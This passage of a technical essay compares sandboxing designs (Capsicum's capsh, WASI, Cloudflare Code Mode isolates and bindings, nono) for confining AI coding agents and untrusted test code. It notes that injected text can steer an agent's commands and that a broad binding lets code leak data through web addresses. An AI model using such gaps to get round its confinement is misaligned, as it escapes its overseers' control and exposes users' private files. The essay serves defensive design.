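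The command line is also weaker evidence of intent when an agent writes it. If Ana types `cat pay.csv`, she almost certainly means `cat` to read that file, but a model that writes the same command after reading a stranger's text may have taken the filename from that text. Plash would be safe for an agent only if the shell itself could reach nothing outside the project, and so could not grant access to payroll.

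Plash's compatibility depends on programs using its library. Programs that make system calls directly, as Go programs normally do on Linux, would fail to open their files. Separate accounts and root directories don't block the network, so the test job would need another mechanism for that.

### Unaware programs under Capsicum

Two of Capsicum's designers and a colleague later tried a similar method on FreeBSD. *Towards oblivious sandboxing with Capsicum* (Anderson, Godfrey and Watson, 2017) describes their attempt to sandbox programs that were not written to run in one. Their tool, capsh, opens the program, its libraries and the folders it may use, then enters capability mode and starts the program there.

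The program will still call open() with a full path, which capability mode forbids. A library called libpreopen replaces that function inside the program:

1. capsh has opened /home/ana/app and recorded the path and its descriptor in a table.
2. The program calls open("/home/ana/app/tests/run.c").
3. libpreopen finds that the path begins with /home/ana/app.
4. It calls openat with the descriptor for `app` and the rest of the path, which capability mode allows.

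The translation is for convenience. The kernel provides the protection, and it refuses the path even if hostile code bypasses libpreopen and calls the kernel directly. A mistake in the library is therefore more likely to break a program than to let it escape, although capsh could still open a folder it shouldn't.

capsh was at an early stage. It ran one simple program at a time, and only if someone could list everything that program would need beforehand. A test suite starts many programs, so capsh could not have run the test job. Anderson hoped to go further. Anderson (2017), in *Oblivious sandboxing*, names compilers as a target, while Anderson, in *Towards Oblivious Sandboxing*, concedes that the method may never work for programs as complex as web browsers.

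### WASI: programs that start with no files

WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, takes the same idea further by having programs compiled to WebAssembly, a compact instruction format. A WebAssembly program runs inside another program, called the host. It has its own memory and can't make system calls, so it can only call functions that the host provides. WASI is a standard set of these functions for files, clocks, random numbers and, in later versions, network connections.

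A WASI program starts with no files. The host opens directories and passes them in, as in this command for Wasmtime, a widely used host:

```text
wasmtime run --dir /home/ana/app::/app tests.wasm
```

Ana's project is at /app inside the program. When the program opens /app/tests/run.c, its C library matches /app to the directory the program has received and requests tests/run.c within that directory from the host, much as libpreopen does. The host rejects any path that leads out of the directory, including through a symbolic link. The program has no path to the SSH key or payroll.

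WASI draws on Capsicum, but a WASI program never has ambient access to files, so it doesn't need to enter a special mode to give that access up. Any call that the host doesn't supply is unavailable to the program. The host program and its translation of WebAssembly into machine code enforce the boundary, so a bug in either could let hostile code escape.

The drawback is compatibility. Somebody has to recompile each tool, and standard WASI has no way for one program to start another. `make` works mainly by starting other programs, and a C compiler often starts a separate assembler and linker.

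| Tool | How it can use WASI |
|---|---|
| Python and Ruby | The interpreters can run on it |
| Clang, a C compiler | Volunteers have built a version that runs on it |
| The usual Rust and Go compilers | They produce programs for it but normally run outside it |
| Shells, make and most package managers | They don't work in the usual way, because they start other programs |

If Ana's tests are in plain Python, they could run this way with access to `app` and the interpreter's own files. Tests that start other programs would fail, and packages that contain machine code would need WASI versions. A separate program would have to download the packages first. WebAssembly tends to run somewhat slower than ordinary machine code. WASI is therefore a good choice for a known set of tools, but it can't yet replace a general coding agent's shell.

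Moving the agent to WebAssembly is easier than moving its tools. In November 2026, Cloudflare (2026) published an experimental version of the Codex agent loop that runs as WebAssembly on its servers. It can call a model and edit stored files, but it doesn't provide WebAssembly versions of every compiler a project might need.

### Code Mode: objects in place of a network

Some agents don't need a shell. *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) describes a design for agents on Cloudflare's servers in which the model writes a short program in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript. The main aim was efficiency. A model normally calls one MCP tool at a time and reads each result before the next call, whereas a program can combine many calls and return only the answer. Varda and Pai also think models are better at writing code than at making tool calls, because their training data contains far more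 code.

The program runs in an isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine from Google Chrome. It has no internet access, and the usual functions for connecting to the internet produce errors. The program gets objects called bindings, each representing a service it may use. When it calls a function on a binding, the request goes to a supervisor outside the isolate, which adds any password or token and contacts the service.

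For Ana's agent, a developer could define a binding like this:

```ts
interface Job {
  readFile(path: string): Promise<string>;
  writeFile(path: string, text: string): Promise<void>;
  runTests(): Promise<string>;
  readIssue(): Promise<string>;
}
```

`readIssue` takes no arguments because the supervisor has already chosen the issue. Code in the isolate can't use it to request the copy of payroll that Ana keeps on GitHub, even if her token covers that repository. With credential masking, the code could request that copy if the token covered it. `readIssue` is a real capability for one issue, and neither the model nor its code handles the token.

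Varda, Pai and Gupta explain in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (2026) why they prefer such objects to a filtering proxy. A proxy has to understand every request that an existing service might accept, including all headers and parameters. Writing a small interface with only the permitted functions is easier. They still support filtering for agents that need an ordinary web interface.

This approach doesn't confine the tests that `runTests` starts. An isolate can't run `make` or a C compiler, so the supervisor has to run the tests in another environment, where a hostile package would have whatever access that environment allows. Code Mode confines the code the model writes, but the test job still needs one of the earlier sandboxes to confine the packages' code.

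Another benefit of removing the shell is that an agent holding only a `Job` can't propose an unsandboxed retry, as Claude Code and Codex can, unless the developer adds a function for it.

### How wide an object can be

A binding restricts code only as much as its functions do. Varda and Pai's example converts an MCP server for reading documentation into functions, one of which fetches any web address. Code with this binding could send data out by putting it in an address, even though the isolate has no network connection. Their claim that the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys" is fair for keys the supervisor keeps, but it doesn't cover other private data or a key that a tool returns by mistake.

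Cloudflare's later work sometimes uses much wider objects. Carey, in *Code Mode*, introduced an MCP server for the whole Cloudflare API. It has one tool for finding operations and another that runs code with a function for making requests. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* shows the second tool in use:

```js
codemode.request({ method: "GET", path: `/zones/${zoneId}/rulesets` })
```

The function hides the credential from the code, but the code chooses the operation by writing a path, so it can request anything the credential permits unless the supervisor checks the request. This resembles the placeholder for Ana's GitHub token and has the same weakness. Cloudflare warns developers that "code execution does not replace authorization" and tells them to check permissions in the tools or in the request function.

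According to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), Code Mode is now on by default in these portals, which let companies offer several MCP servers at one address. The portal gives the model one tool for running code instead of the separate tools. This shortens the model's prompt but doesn't restrict what the original tools can do.

Isolates' main advantage is speed. Varda and colleagues say an isolate starts in a few milliseconds, about a hundredth of the time a typical container takes, and uses a few megabytes of memory. An agent can therefore run each piece of code in a fresh isolate. Varda and colleagues admit that security bugs are more common in the JavaScript engine than in the software that runs virtual machines. Cloudflare adds a second sandbox around the isolates and says it installs fixes for the engine within hours. Anyone running isolates on their own server would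 have to provide such defenses themselves.

Cloudflare has also accepted that agents sometimes need Linux. *Cloudflare te regala un ordenador a tu agente* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes a package released in August that lets the agent choose between an isolate and a full container, with the same files in both. The container is for jobs such as running npm or programs compiled for Linux. Cloudflare expects containers to handle less than 10% of the work. For a coding agent, that share may include most builds and tests, which are also where hostile packages run.

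### Testing the "capability-based" label

Several agent tools now use the term "capability" to describe their security. InfoQ's *Cloudflare OS* (2026) applies it to a platform where a company's staff can build applications and connect agents to internal systems. The sandboxing tool nono uses the term for the permissions it enforces with Landlock on Linux or Seatbelt on a Mac.

The five questions give a fairer comparison than the label does. The nono column assumes an allow list and the Linux version, and reflects what Landlock can enforce:

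| | SHILL's sandbox | WASI | Code Mode | Nono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can code reach before any grant? | Some system settings, read-only | Clocks and random numbers, in a typical host | Nothing outside the isolate | File actions that Landlock can't restrict, such as chmod |
| Is a name enough? | Only inside granted directories | Only inside granted directories | Only if a function accepts names | Only inside granted folders |
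| How small and brief is a grant? | Some operations on one file, for one run | Usually one directory, for one run | One function, for one run | One file, for one tool call |
| What about new files and services? | Closed outside granted directories | Closed outside granted directories | Closed, unless an existing function covers them | Closed outside granted folders |
| Who acts for the code? | Any service it can connect to | The host | The supervisor and the services behind it | The credential proxy and any local service it can reach |

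Nono is partly a capability system, because its grants can be small and can apply to a single tool call. But the grants are still Landlock rules about paths rather than handles, so a compiler that accepts filenames from an untrusted caller can write to the wrong one of two files it has permission to write.

SHILL has the same weakness inside its sandbox, so this is not a reason to dismiss nono. For the test job, a narrow allow list in nono would keep a hostile package from reading payroll and the SSH key, just as SHILL would. The label becomes misleading when the list is broad, such as one that covers Ana's whole home folder.

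On Cloudflare's platform, the label fits an agent that receives an object for one issue, but it fits much less well if that object can send any request to an API.
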